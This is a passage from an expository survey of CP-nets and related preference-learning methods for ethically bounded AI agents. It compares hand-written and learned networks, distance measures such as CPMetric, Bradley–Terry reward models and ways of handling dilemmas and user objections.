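These objections concern opaque programs and poor data, and a CP-net can itself be learned. For example, the same paper suggests that an agent could start with probabilities for the possible orders in each table and revise them until one order is certain.

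A learned CP-net partly answers the first objection. If a program recommends white wine over red with fish, it can point to the row for fish. If it recommends meat with red wine over fish with white, it can list the swaps that lead from one to the other. But the explanation does not justify the tables themselves. The row for fish may have been learned from 40 bills, and the explanation would sound just as convincing if the row were wrong.

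Learning a CP-net does not address the second objection. If the kitchen often runs out of meat, the bills will mislead a learner that fills in tables as much as they would a neural network. A reader can spot a wrong row in a table more easily than an error in a neural network, but only if they already know what the row should be.

### Writing duties as a network

A hand-written network depends on what its author thought of rather than on a sample of choices. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Cattown, a town of cat lovers whose mayor, Mary, has made rules about pets and fences. The paper's network has these tables.

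| Variable | Condition | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | none | no dog better than a dog |
| Fence | dog | fence better than no fence |
| Fence | no dog | no fence better than a fence |
| Colour of the fence | fence | white better than any other colour |
| Cat | none | tie |
| Bobcat | none | no row |

The duty to fence in a dog is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has broken another duty. Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can't express it. Something is obligatory in that logic if it is true in every ideal world. An ideal Cattown has no dogs and therefore no fences, so there can be no duty to build one.

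A CP-net can express the duty because it has more than two levels. It ranks a house with no dog and no fence first, then one with a fence but no dog, then one with both, and last one with a dog but no fence. A house with a dog should therefore have a fence, but any house with a dog still ranks below any house without one.

These tables have the same structure as those of the dinner network, and the same odd consequence. Mary never said whether a pointless fence is worse than a fenced dog, but the network ranks the fenced dog lower because a fault in a parent counts for more than a fault in its child. Mary may agree with this ranking, but she has to notice it first, and it doesn't appear in any row of the tables.

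#### Duties that depend on something optional

Calegari and colleagues translate rules into tables mechanically. The conditions of a duty become parents, the duty becomes a strict order, and an explicit freedom to do either becomes a tie. They prove that the resulting order satisfies the rules, and they suggest checking the network for cycles to see whether the rules are contradictory.

However, the translation can turn sensible rules into a contradiction. Suppose Mary adds that a house with a cat should have a cat flap and a house without a cat should not. Because the cat table is a tie, no ranking can satisfy the network, as with the diner who is indifferent between meat and fish but wants the wine to suit the main course. If Mary drops the rule for houses without cats, the contradiction disappears, but the ties then imply that a flap is better in those houses too. This happens because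 a tie holds all else being equal, so it equates a house that satisfies the flap rule with one to which the rule doesn't apply.

Leaving the cat table empty would avoid this, but the network would then no longer distinguish cats, which the rules expressly allow, from bobcats, which they don't mention. Calegari and colleagues wanted CP-nets to capture that distinction.

#### What the author leaves out

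John, a resident of Cattown, keeps a bobcat. Mary thinks he should have asked for permission, while John thinks he may do whatever the rules don't forbid. The network can't settle their dispute, because no chain of swaps connects a house with a bobcat to one without. Awad and colleagues deliberately left the table for the location of a queue empty, but the empty table in Cattown is a gap in the rules.

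This gap is visible because the list of variables includes bobcats. If a resident buys a python, which is not on the list, the network treats the house exactly like one without a python, and nothing in the tables shows the omission.

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways in which written rules fail. The rules may not cover a case that nobody foresaw, such as the bobcat, or following them strictly may lead to an unacceptable result, as it might when a blind visitor arrives in Cattown with a guide dog. The paper cites Aristotle's view that a good judge needs equity, the ability to correct or supplement the law in such cases. A program that has only the tables can't correct or supplement them.

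They also point out that a rule as simple as "don't lie" requires a machine to recognise which statements are lies. Learning the tables from data doesn't remove this difficulty, because either kind of network can only be applied once something has determined the value of each variable.

### When several people write the rules

If several people supply statements for a network, the statements may contradict each other. A learner often resolves contradictions by discarding the fewest or least important answers. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) instead studies how to find weaker statements that everyone might accept.

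The examples are dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person prefers the reverse. A possible middle ground is that, without the dogs, saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children. The first person's view implies this, and the second person can accept it if the dogs were the reason for the disagreement.

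In general, George and Ozaki require a middle ground to meet five conditions:

1. It is consistent and rules something out.
2. If all the original statements are consistent together, it is equivalent to all of them combined.
3. Each of its statements is compatible with every single statement anyone made.
4. Each of its statements follows from what at least one person said.
5. No stronger set of statements meets the other four conditions.

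Under the third condition, a middle ground can still conflict with one person's statements taken together. Suppose four people need rescuing. Ann would save the first before the second and the third before the fourth, and Bob would do the opposite in both cases. Ann's statements imply that she would save the first and third together before the second and fourth. Bob could accept this conclusion alongside either one of his statements, but not both. Likewise, Ann could accept the opposite conclusion, which follows from Bob's statements, alongside either one of hers, but not both. There are therefore at least two middle grounds, one favouring Ann and the other Bob, and the conditions don't determine which to use.

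In other cases there is no middle ground. For lexicographic models, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one exists, because it only needs to check two statements per variable. George and Ozaki also study models that can add up several features at one level, such as adults and children. For these models, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete.

They did not apply the method to CP-nets, which they describe as perhaps more convincing but less tractable. A group of experts could still use the conditions to test a proposed compromise, but someone would have to decide what to do when there are two middle grounds or none.

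### Three ways to compare two networks

One can compare a learned network with a hand-written one by their arrows, the orders they entail, or how well they predict people's choices. These measures can give very different results, even for the dinner network.

Reversing the network's main-course table, so that fish is better than meat, changes the order to fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white. This reverses four of the six pairs of meals, because every meal with fish now ranks above every meal with meat. Reversing only the fish row of the wine table makes red better with either main course. This reverses the order of fish-white and fish-red and leaves meat-white and fish-red unranked relative to each other.

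The table below also includes the network in which red is always better and the main course has to suit the wine. The last column gives the mean code length for the 100 restaurant bills, divided by the number of variables, so lower is better.

| Network | Arrow | Distance between orders | Score on the bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner network | main course to wine | 0 | 0.30 |
| Main-course table reversed | main course to wine | 0.67 | 0.40 |
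| Fish row of the wine table reversed | none | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Main course has to suit the wine | wine to main course | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The second network has the same arrows as the first but ranks most pairs the opposite way. The bills are equally consistent with the first and fourth networks, although the two disagree on half the pairs. So a learned network may predict purchases as well as an expert's and still rank many outcomes differently.

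#### The distance between two orders

The distances in the table follow a definition by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*. It extends Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, to orders that leave some pairs unranked. For each pair of outcomes:

- if both networks rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it, add 0;
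- if they rank it in opposite ways, add 1;
- if only one of them ranks it, add a penalty *p*, which is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

The total is then divided by the number of pairs that at least one of the networks ranks. With *p* = 0.5, reversing the main-course table gives 4/6, or 0.67, and reversing the fish row gives 1.5/6, or 0.25.

The penalty *p* can't be below 0.5, because the distance between two networks could then be greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose one network ranks meat-white above fish-red, a second leaves the pair unranked, and a third ranks fish-red higher. The first and third are 1 apart on this pair. If *p* were 0.4, each would be 0.4 from the second, for a total of only 0.8.

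Counting every pair soon becomes impractical as variables are added. With nine two-valued variables, the calculation took about 33 seconds for a single pair of networks. Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method exists. They also offer a proof that even recognising a distance of zero is hard, but the proof doesn't seem to apply to the acyclic networks they study. They note that the distance is zero only if the two networks have the same arrows and tables. A program can check this row by row.

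#### A faster estimate

Loreggia and colleagues therefore estimate the distance directly from the tables. Their first estimate requires an order of the variables that puts parents before children in both networks. It works as follows:

1. Give each variable the same parents in both networks, copying rows where necessary. If red is always better, for example, the wine table gets one row for meat and an identical one for fish.
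2. Complete each network's order into a full ranking, in which the earliest variable that differs decides between two outcomes.
3. Count the pairs on which the two rankings disagree, and divide by the total number of pairs.

A formula can replace the counting in the third step. With *n* two-valued variables, a row that differs between the networks reverses 2^(*f* + *n* − 1 − *q*) pairs, where *f* is the number of variables that come after the row's variable and *q* is the number of its parents. For the main course, *f* is 1 and *q* is 0, which gives four pairs. For the fish row of the wine table, *f* is 0 and *q* is 1, which gives one pair.

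The estimate for the fish row is 1/6, or about 0.17, compared with a true distance of 0.25. The full ranking puts meat-white above fish-red even for the network that doesn't rank them, so the estimate doesn't count that difference.

The formula also shows that the effect of reversing a row depends on the row's position. With seven variables there are 8,128 pairs of outcomes. Reversing the only row of the first variable reverses 4,096 of them, while reversing one row of the last variable reverses only one if that variable has all the others as parents.

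Loreggia and colleagues' second estimate doesn't require a shared order of the variables, so it can compare networks whose arrows point in opposite directions. It uses the number of children instead of the number of later variables. The printed formula divides by a total that counts each table once instead of counting each of its rows, which would put a completely reversed dinner network at a distance of 1.2. This is presumably a misprint, because the distance should never exceed 1.

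Loreggia and colleagues tested the estimates on random networks, taking three at a time and using each estimate to judge which of two was closer to the third. When all three shared an order of the variables, the first estimate was wrong about 9 per cent of the time and the second about 13 per cent. For nine variables, both took about 27 milliseconds. The average error was at most about 10 per cent of the true distance, but overestimates cancel underestimates in this average, so individual errors may be larger. They used random networks because they had no real ones, so the error rates may differ for networks that people write or that programs learn from people.

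Distances also exist for related models. *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Li and Kazimipour, 2018) counts the pairs of outcomes on which two trees disagree, even if the trees rank the features differently. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) compares CP-nets whose constraints make some outcomes impossible. Its measure uses the Hamming distance between outcomes, the number of variables in which they differ. Constraints matter for a product configurator because two networks might disagree mainly about cars that can't be built.

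#### Estimating the distance with a neural network

*CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) trains a neural network to estimate the distance between two CP-nets. The network receives each CP-net as two matrices, one describing its arrows and the other its tables. Two encoders each turn one CP-net into a list of numbers, and further layers estimate the distance from the two lists.

The second matrix has a column for every combination of the other variables' values. With seven two-valued variables, it has 448 entries, one for each swap. With twenty, it would have more than ten million. CPMetric avoids listing every pair of outcomes, but its input still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

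Loreggia and colleagues generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from four to seven variables. They trained the neural network on pairs from 900 of these, tested it on pairs from the other 100, and repeated this with ten different splits. Only 488 different networks exist for three variables. The table compares the average absolute error of the best version of CPMetric with that of the earlier estimate that doesn't need a shared order.

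| Variables | CPMetric | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.025 | 0.037 |

CPMetric was also faster than the earlier estimate. With seven variables, it took 0.14 milliseconds to determine which of two networks was closer to a third, compared with 4.65 milliseconds.

The results were less consistent when CPMetric had to place each distance in one of ten equal intervals. Loreggia and colleagues write that the F-score was above 70 per cent at every size, but their results for seven variables reach only 69 per cent. At that size, one of the three versions was off by 0.38 intervals on average, while the earlier estimate was off by 0.33. The neural network's advantage also shrank as the number of variables grew, and nobody tested it beyond seven.

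CPMetric may also be least reliable when the learner has done well, because the learned network will then be nearly identical to the expert's. Most pairs of random networks are a moderate distance apart, so CPMetric's training data contain few nearly identical pairs.

### One network for preferences and one for ethics

Loreggia and colleagues wanted a distance partly so that an agent could hold two networks at once. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the scheme. One CP-net represents a person's preferences and the other represents ethical priorities. The agent then makes a decision in two steps:

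1. Measure the distance between the networks. If it is below a first threshold, follow the person's preferences.
2. Otherwise, go down the person's ranking until an outcome is close enough to what the ethical network recommends, according to a second threshold.

Suppose the diner has the dinner network, and the ethical network is the same except that fish is better than meat. The distance between the two networks is 0.67. If the first threshold is 0.5, the agent goes on to the second step. The ethical network recommends fish-white, which the diner ranks third, after meat-red and meat-white.

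The result depends on how the agent measures the distance between two meals. If it counts the features that differ and allows one difference, it rejects meat-red and serves meat-white, which is the worst of the four meals in the ethical ranking and which the diner likes less than meat-red. If it instead counts places in the ethical ranking and allows a drop of one place, it rejects both meals with meat and serves fish-white. This is a much better compromise, so the choice of measure matters at least as much as the threshold.

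The first threshold has a more serious problem, which is that the distance gives every pair of outcomes the same weight, however serious or unlikely the case. Rossi's *Moral Preferences* gives the example of a butler robot that has to make dinner but must not cook the cat, even if the fridge is empty. Suppose that whether to cook the cat is the last of seven variables, and the owner's network differs from the ethical one only in the row for an empty fridge and one particular combination of the other values. By the first estimate, the networks disagree on one pair in 8,128. That distance is far below any sensible threshold, so the robot follows the owner's preferences and cooks the cat.

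Rossi also suggests merging the two networks so that the moral order has priority and preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. The robot would then leave the cat alone, because a single moral row is enough to override the owner. But merging can create cycles if, for example, one network makes the wine depend on the main course and the other makes the main course depend on the wine.

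*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) presents this kind of two-network procedure and reports that following the ethical principles doesn't make decisions much worse by the person's own preferences. This result is reassuring for users, but it can't show whether the ethical network contains the right principles.

Either network in the scheme can be learned instead of hand-written. An agent could learn the preferences from purchases and take the ethical priorities from a written code. The ethical limits can also be learned from examples. Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns them from parents' examples of films their children may and may not watch. Its designer sets how much weight the limits have against how much the viewer is expected to like each film. These limits aren't a CP-net, and Rossi and Mattei leave open how to measure the distance between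 a set of rules and something learned in another form.

### Choosing between the two sources

None of the studies of purchases, dilemmas or queue-jumping tested an expert's hand-written network and a learned one on the same new answers. The evidence for preferring either kind is therefore indirect.

The queue-jumping survey comes closest to a direct comparison of accuracy. The simple rule about wanting the main service matched about 56 per cent of the answers, and the fitted network predicted 78.7 per cent. But the network also had each participant's own ratings, and nobody presented the rule as an expert's best attempt. The Life Jacket participants' stated priorities don't show whether learned or hand-written networks are more accurate either, because the study fitted and scored them differently from the inferred ones.

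The Renault data would allow a fair comparison. Product managers could write a network for the small car's 48 attributes, and researchers could score it on the same held-back sales as the learned networks, which were right about 85 per cent of the time. A learned network would probably score higher, because it would be fitted to the same kind of sales that the test uses. The scores would be little help in judging an ethical network, which is sometimes meant to overrule people's choices. For example, the network could still be a good statement of Mary's rules even if some of Cattown's dog lovers kept dogs anyway.

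A hand-written network handles rare cases better than a learned one, provided that its author thought of the right variables. An author who fills in complete tables has to consider every row, even one for a combination that occurs once in ten thousand dinners. A learner may have no data for that row, and learning usually counts as successful even if it leaves errors in rare cases. Records of choices also omit options that nobody would consider. For example, restaurant bills don't show that customers would refuse to eat cat, so a learner has no evidence for that rule. Rossi warns that learning from behaviour could miss basic ethical principles in this way, but adds that rules meant to cover every situation work only in very narrow domains.

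Changing a row is equally easy in either kind of network, and the effect is equally hard to foresee. With seven variables, one changed row can reverse a single pair of outcomes or half of all pairs. An author can compute the distance between the old and new versions before adopting the change, which would at least reveal unexpectedly large effects. In a learned network, the next round of training may also undo the correction unless someone corrects the data or locks the row. But a learned network can adapt when people's tastes change, as the algorithms that learn from a stream of comparisons do, whereas someone has to remember to revise a hand-written one.

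An auditor can read the tables of both kinds of network, but can also ask the person who wrote a hand-written one for reasons. Mary, for example, can explain why fences should be white. For a learned row, the auditor can find out how many choices support it, but not whether those choices reflect a preference, a special offer or an item being out of stock. Neither kind of network guarantees a quick answer about which of two outcomes is preferred. Loreggia and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that this could be unacceptable when an agent has to choose quickly between two catastrophic options. Either kind may also leave such a pair unranked.

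The effort each approach takes is harder to compare because no study measured both. With seven two-valued variables and at most two parents each, someone writing a network by hand fills in at most 23 rows, which may take an afternoon if the answers are clear. Answers to moral questions often aren't, and Rossi considers a moral ordering even harder to elicit than ordinary preferences. A learning algorithm can use records a company already has, such as the Renault sales records that Gimenez and Mengin used, but moral judgements usually have to be collected. The queue-jumping network required a survey, and researchers still set most of its structure by hand.

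## Specifying an agent's preferences from learned models

Suppose a household robot has learned the dinner network without error. It still needs to know what the restaurant is serving before it can order. If the diner brings a guest, the robot has to decide whose tastes to follow. The menu may include a dish that never came up during learning, and the diner may send back whatever the robot orders.

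### Recognising the variables

An agent will often be unsure of the value of a variable. Suppose the robot's camera gives a 90 per cent chance that the main course is meat and a 10 per cent chance that it is fish. Red wine is probably right, but white gives the better result on average if the wrong wine is more than nine times as bad with fish as with meat. The dinner network ranks the wines for each main course but doesn't show how much better one is than the other, so it can't determine which wine the robot should choose.

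Morally relevant variables are often hard to detect. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) proposes a personal ethical profile for a digital assistant that deals with automated services on someone's behalf. One of its scenarios is a private park with ripe fruit on the trees, an open gate and nobody around. The designers encode it in yes-or-no variables such as "private property", "no one observing" and "access control not activated". People who answer the questionnaire get these facts from the text, but an assistant in a real park would have to work them out. Another scenario, a queue at a post office, includes the variable "chaotic situation", which no sensor measures directly.

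An agent can avoid the list of variables by using a reward model, which gives each possible response a numerical score. Developers commonly use such models to train language models on people's preferences. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. This removes the need to name the variables and set their values, but it also means that nobody can look up which of the numbers stands for meat. If such a model recommends the wrong wine, it is hard to tell whether it got the dish or the diner's taste wrong.

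### Strength of preference and risk

The scores of a reward model look like the strengths of preference that a CP-net lacks. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response *y* to response *y′* in context *x* is

σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here *r* is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90 per cent. The learner picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

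Pukdee and colleagues point out that these probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores can show which of two dinners is better, but not whether either is good enough to order.

The differences measure how reliably someone makes a choice, not how much she cares about it. Suppose a woman takes 11 dollars over 10 in 99 cases out of 100, and chooses keeping her job over losing it just as reliably. Both differences are 4.6. An agent that treated them as strengths of preference would accept a gamble with an even chance of losing her job or gaining her an extra dollar.

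The model can also fail to fit an ordinary person. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits exactly only if the odds in favour of one response over another equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. The odds along a chain of comparisons must therefore multiply. Suppose the diner with the dinner network answers each of the four swaps correctly nine times in ten, or at odds of 9 to 1. The chain from meat-red through meat-white and fish-white to fish-red then implies odds of 729 to 1 for meat-red over fish-red, but her actual odds are 9 to 1. If the data contain each swap equally often, the best fit predicts about 81 per cent for the three swaps in the chain and 99 per cent for the fourth. It still gives the right meal the higher probability in every swap, but all four probabilities should be 90 per cent.

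More data won't eliminate the error when no set of scores can fit people's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learner converges on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Changing which questions people answer can therefore change the scores even if nobody's preferences change. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when some set of scores could fit the preferences, and by 6.6 points when none could.

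They also show that the model is sure to fit if the data collector draws the preferred and the rejected response independently of each other. They treat it as a warning sign if one response is an edited version of the other. Every swap is such a pair, since its outcomes differ in a single variable. But independence is sufficient, not necessary, so the model may still fit a questionnaire made of swaps. Whether it fits depends on whether the odds multiply, and in the diner's answers they don't.

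Neither kind of model gives the diner's attitude to risk. Suppose she can have fish with white wine for certain, or a surprise menu that is equally likely to be meat with red or fish with red. The dinner network ranks one possible surprise above the certain meal and the other below it. If her four meals are worth 100, 90, 80 and 0 to her, from best to worst, the certain meal is better, because it is worth 80 and the surprise is worth 50 on average. If they are worth 100, 30, 20 and 0, the surprise is better, because it is still worth 50 on average and the certain meal is worth only 20. Both sets of values fit the network. To find out which is right, the learner would have to offer her gambles, and none of the comparisons or purchases used to learn CP-nets include any.

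### Whose answers count

If 60 diners always prefer meat to fish and 40 always prefer fish, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled answers gives meat an advantage of about 0.41. A single diner who chose meat six times in ten would produce the same score, even though the group needs two menus and the single diner needs only one. Pooling causes a similar problem for CP-nets, as the restaurant bills showed, but a designer can at least keep a separate network for each person and look for the rows where the networks differ.

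*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) separates what people mean by a value from how much it matters to them. The method starts with a list of names for the relevant values. The learner then fits a set of weights for each agent and a *grounding function*, which scores how well each action in each situation accords with each value. An action's total reward is the weighted sum of its scores. The training data are demonstrations of what the agents did and comparisons between courses of action.

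This makes some disagreements easier to interpret. Two drivers might agree on which route is safer and differ only in how much weight they give to safety. But if a group has to share one grounding, a person who means something different by "fairness" will seem not to care about it. The weights can also be hard to recover. In one of the two simulated test cases, drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the values are correlated. If the quickest route is usually also the cheapest, you can't tell from a driver's choices which of the two she cares about.

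Another option is to model the disagreement. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026), in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, consider a ride-hailing platform whose drivers often ignore the recommended route. Their method uses the share of drivers on each road to learn a *distribution* of preferences that depends on the roads' features. The platform draws many sets of preferences from this distribution, predicts which routes the drivers would take under each, and assigns drivers to riders to minimise the average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases.

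In simulations, this reduced what Hudson and colleagues call post-decision surprise by a factor of 2.4 to 114, compared with a method that was given the drivers' exact average preferences but ignored risk. Surprise is the squared difference between the expected and predicted cost, so even a 114-fold reduction makes the error only about eleven times smaller. Compared with other risk-aware methods, the factor was 1.6 to 25. Results were rarely worse than those methods predicted, so much of the gain came from avoiding overly pessimistic predictions.

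A probabilistic CP-net could supply samples in the same way, but not the costs. Even Hudson and colleagues' method doesn't learn how cautious to be. The designers set the 5 per cent themselves, and riders might have chosen another figure.

None of these models determines whose answers a designer should collect. Donati and colleagues give each user control over matters that the law leaves open, and assume that the systems the assistant deals with will enforce firm legal and ethical limits. They accept that this empowers people with opposing values, and compare it to valuing a free press whatever the papers print. But some of their examples affect a third person. An assistant might have to decide whether to swap its user's appointment at a public office for the later one of a man in a wheelchair. The profile contains only the user's answers, so the man's view counts only as far as she chose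 to consider it or the law requires it.

### Situations unlike the data

The dinner network uses the same wine ranking for fish whatever the dessert, including desserts nobody asked about. This is useful when the arrows are right, but the network doesn't show which rankings come from answers and which from the assumption that dessert doesn't matter. The tables also don't cover new values, so if the restaurant serves duck, the main-course table doesn't rank it and the wine table has no row for it.

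Donati and colleagues try to carry answers over to new cases by describing actions more abstractly. The designer rates each action from 1 to 5 on four possible reasons for it: its consequences for others, its consequences for oneself, social norms and personal experience. For the fruit, taking some is rated (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it is rated (5, 2, 5, 4). The user picks an action and rates her own reasons on the same scales. If the two sets of ratings are similar enough, the profile records that, in this setting and with these two kinds of action available, she tends to choose the kind she picked.

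Similarity is the sum of the smaller of the two ratings for each reason, divided by the sum of the larger ones. A user who takes the fruit and gives the ratings (1, 5, 1, 5) scores 9/12, or 0.75, which is above a threshold of 0.7. The assistant can later look for a recorded choice between similar kinds of action in a similar setting, even one that doesn't involve fruit.

Usually no recorded case will match exactly. Donati and colleagues list several possible responses, including doing nothing, choosing at random, and using the case whose setting differs in the fewest variables. They leave the choice to whoever builds or configures the assistant. They collected no answers, so there is no evidence yet about which response people would want.

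Recorded choices can represent one pattern that a CP-net can't. Someone may choose the apple when offered an apple, a peach and a pear, but choose the peach when there is no pear. Each row of a preference table has a single order, so it can't rank the apple both above and below the peach unless the designer makes the menu itself a variable. Recorded choices keep each menu separate, but the assistant can then no longer safely apply what it learned from three options to a choice between two of them.

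#### Whether the data reach the new case

A reward model scores any input, even an unfamiliar one. Suppose people have compared restaurant dinners with each other and home-cooked dinners with each other, but never one kind with the other. If each dinner has its own score, adding ten to the score of every restaurant dinner doesn't change the model's predictions for any of these comparisons. The model will still rank restaurant dinners against home-cooked ones, but that ranking is arbitrary. In a CP-net, the missing preference between eating out and eating in would appear as an empty table.

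Pukdee and colleagues propose measuring this problem by connectivity, which is low if two reward models could nearly agree on the training comparisons and still disagree widely on the cases where the agent will use them. They trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on new comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. The margin in this table is the typical difference between the scores of two responses.

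| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that both wide margins and good connectivity are necessary. Four datasets are weak evidence for that, especially as PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. Another reward model also supplied the correct answers in the test, so the accuracy measures agreement with that model, not with people. Even so, designers can calculate connectivity before they deploy a model if they know what kinds of cases it will be used on.

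#### Asking the user

An agent that recognises a hard case can ask the user what to do. In *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, Chaput observes that a single score hides conflicts between values. Suppose three actions satisfy two moral values to the degrees (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their averages are equal, so an agent that compares only averages has no basis for choosing among them. If it keeps the values separate, it can recognise that the first action is a compromise and that each of the others satisfies one value at the expense of the other.

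During training, Chaput's agent tries out actions and estimates how well each one serves each value. It favours the actions it has tried least, because a poor estimate can create a false dilemma. For example, an action that scores (0.8, 0.7) seems to conflict with one that scores (1, 0.3). But if the agent has tried the second action only once, and its true score is (0.75, 0.3), the first is better on both values and there is no dilemma. After training, the agent takes the best action if there is one. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose and applies her answer to later dilemmas in the same context.

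An agent could ask the user about pairs that a CP-net leaves unranked, since these are often trade-offs. But a CP-net often leaves most pairs unranked, and few users would put up with that many questions. A CP-net also can't store an answer such as a preference for riches and rain over poverty and sun, so the agent would need a separate list of settled trade-offs and a rule for when two situations count as the same context. The agent would apply old answers where they don't belong if the contexts were too broad, and would keep asking if they were too narrow.

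### When a person objects

Suppose the diner sends back a glass of red wine that came with meat. The row for meat in the wine table may be wrong, or her preference may depend on the weather, which isn't a parent of wine. But the camera may also have mistaken fish for meat, or the bottle may have been corked, and in those cases the robot should not change its preference tables. A CP-net helps the diner find the row that led to the order, which is the right place to start, but neither she nor the robot can tell from it which explanation is true.

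Developers can't change a reward model's preferences by editing a row in a table. They have to add comparisons and retrain it, which may alter other scores as well. One possible remedy is to extract readable rules from a trained model, as Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) did in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*.

In one study, 54 people each sorted 21 Italian recipes in three overlapping lists. This gave 210 pairs per person, about 17 per cent of them with an uncertain order. Neural networks, each trained on one person's pairs, predicted held-out pairs with an average accuracy of 82.7 per cent. The researchers then used ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to find up to five rules that reproduced a network's answers. Each rule raises or lowers a recipe's penalty, and the rules have priority levels, so that lower levels matter only when recipes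 tie on the higher ones. In one set of rules, dairy products count against a first course but not against other dishes, a kind of condition that a preference table can also express.

The results cover the ten people whose networks were the most accurate. Rules meant to describe a whole network agreed with it on 65 to 74 per cent of test pairs. Rules for a single prediction, learned from 105 slightly altered copies of the pair in question, agreed with the network in 80 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers reduced the number of features. These figures exclude the some 5 to 10 per cent of cases in which ILASP found no rule.

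When the rules describing a whole network disagree with it on a quarter of the pairs or more, a user may object to a rule that the network doesn't follow, and correcting the rule wouldn't change the network. CP-nets avoid these problems because the agent acts directly on their tables.

Fossemò and colleagues also had ILASP learn directly from people's answers rather than from a network. After training on 157 pairs, the best rules predicted 77.5 per cent of the other 53. That is below the networks' average, and the real gap is probably larger, since the ten people tested had the most accurate networks. But an agent could act on such rules, so correcting them would change its behaviour. The search took about 43 hours on average, while a faster version took less than a minute but predicted only 71 to 72 per cent.

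Users will object only to rules they understand. Fossemò and colleagues plan to have language models translate the rules into plain sentences, so that people without training can judge them. The translations would also need to be checked, because a fluent sentence can leave out a condition such as "in first courses".

#### Changed tastes and changed facts

Some objections concern facts. Suppose someone wants a certain pill only when she has a headache, and then learns that the pill does nothing. Her preference about the pill should no longer depend on the headache. A CP-net has an arrow from the headache to the pill but no record of the reason for it, so the arrow stays until somebody removes it.

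Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, uses this example to argue that causal knowledge should constrain what people's preferences depend on. He defines the value of *x* given *y* numerically, as *u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*y*), the value *x* adds once *y* is in place. Under his condition, once the direct effects of *x* are given, the value of *x* doesn't depend on anything else except the causes of *x*. For example, suppose an antibiotic directly affects only a patient's symptoms and the chance of a bad reaction. Once we know whether the symptoms eased and whether the reaction occurred, a risk factor for the reaction no longer affects the value of giving the drug.

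The arrows in Vassend's graphs run from causes to effects, while those in a CP-net run from a variable to the preferences that depend on it. With both graphs, an agent could tell which values to revise after learning a new fact and which to keep. But Vassend's method needs numerical values and a causal graph that includes every effect shared by any two of its variables, and a CP-net provides neither. If orange juice and a medicine together cause a side effect that the graph omits, the agent will wrongly value each independently of the other. Causal knowledge also doesn't help when an objection is purely a matter of taste, since no fact about digestion explains why the diner likes white wine with fish.

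### Structure by hand, tables from data

As a compromise, designers can choose the variables and arrows, then use people's answers to fill in the tables. This removes the need for questions to find the arrows and settles their direction, which purchase records can leave undetermined. Designers can also fix a few rows in advance, such as the preference against cooking the cat.

The division of labour also looks natural. A sommelier knows that the choice of wine usually depends on the food, and only the diner knows which wine she likes with fish. If the sommelier leaves an arrow out of the network, the diner will soon notice that the robot chooses the wrong wine for her.

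Moral judgements offer fewer such corrections, and the part specified by hand may contain most of the moral content. Once Awad and colleagues had left the queue-jumper's benefit out of the judgement's parents, collecting more answers could not add it to the tables. In value-system learning, a concern missing from the list of values can't receive a weight. Even in the study of recipes, the researchers grouped 277 ingredients into 12 broad classes for ILASP and set the importance of each ingredient in each recipe by hand. These choices matter little for recipes, but grouping people or harms in a similar way would already be a moral decision.

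In Donati and colleagues' questionnaire, the designer's hand-made ratings can also filter the users' answers. A user might take the fruit because it would otherwise rot and she means to share it with her neighbours. She might then rate her reasons (5, 2, 3, 5), with consequences for others at the top. The designer, who saw only a selfish reason for taking the fruit, rated the act (1, 4, 1, 3). The similarity is 7/17, or about 0.41, so her answer is excluded from the profile as inconsistent. Users who share the designer's view of the act are more likely to have their choices recorded, so the finished profiles will seem to confirm that view.

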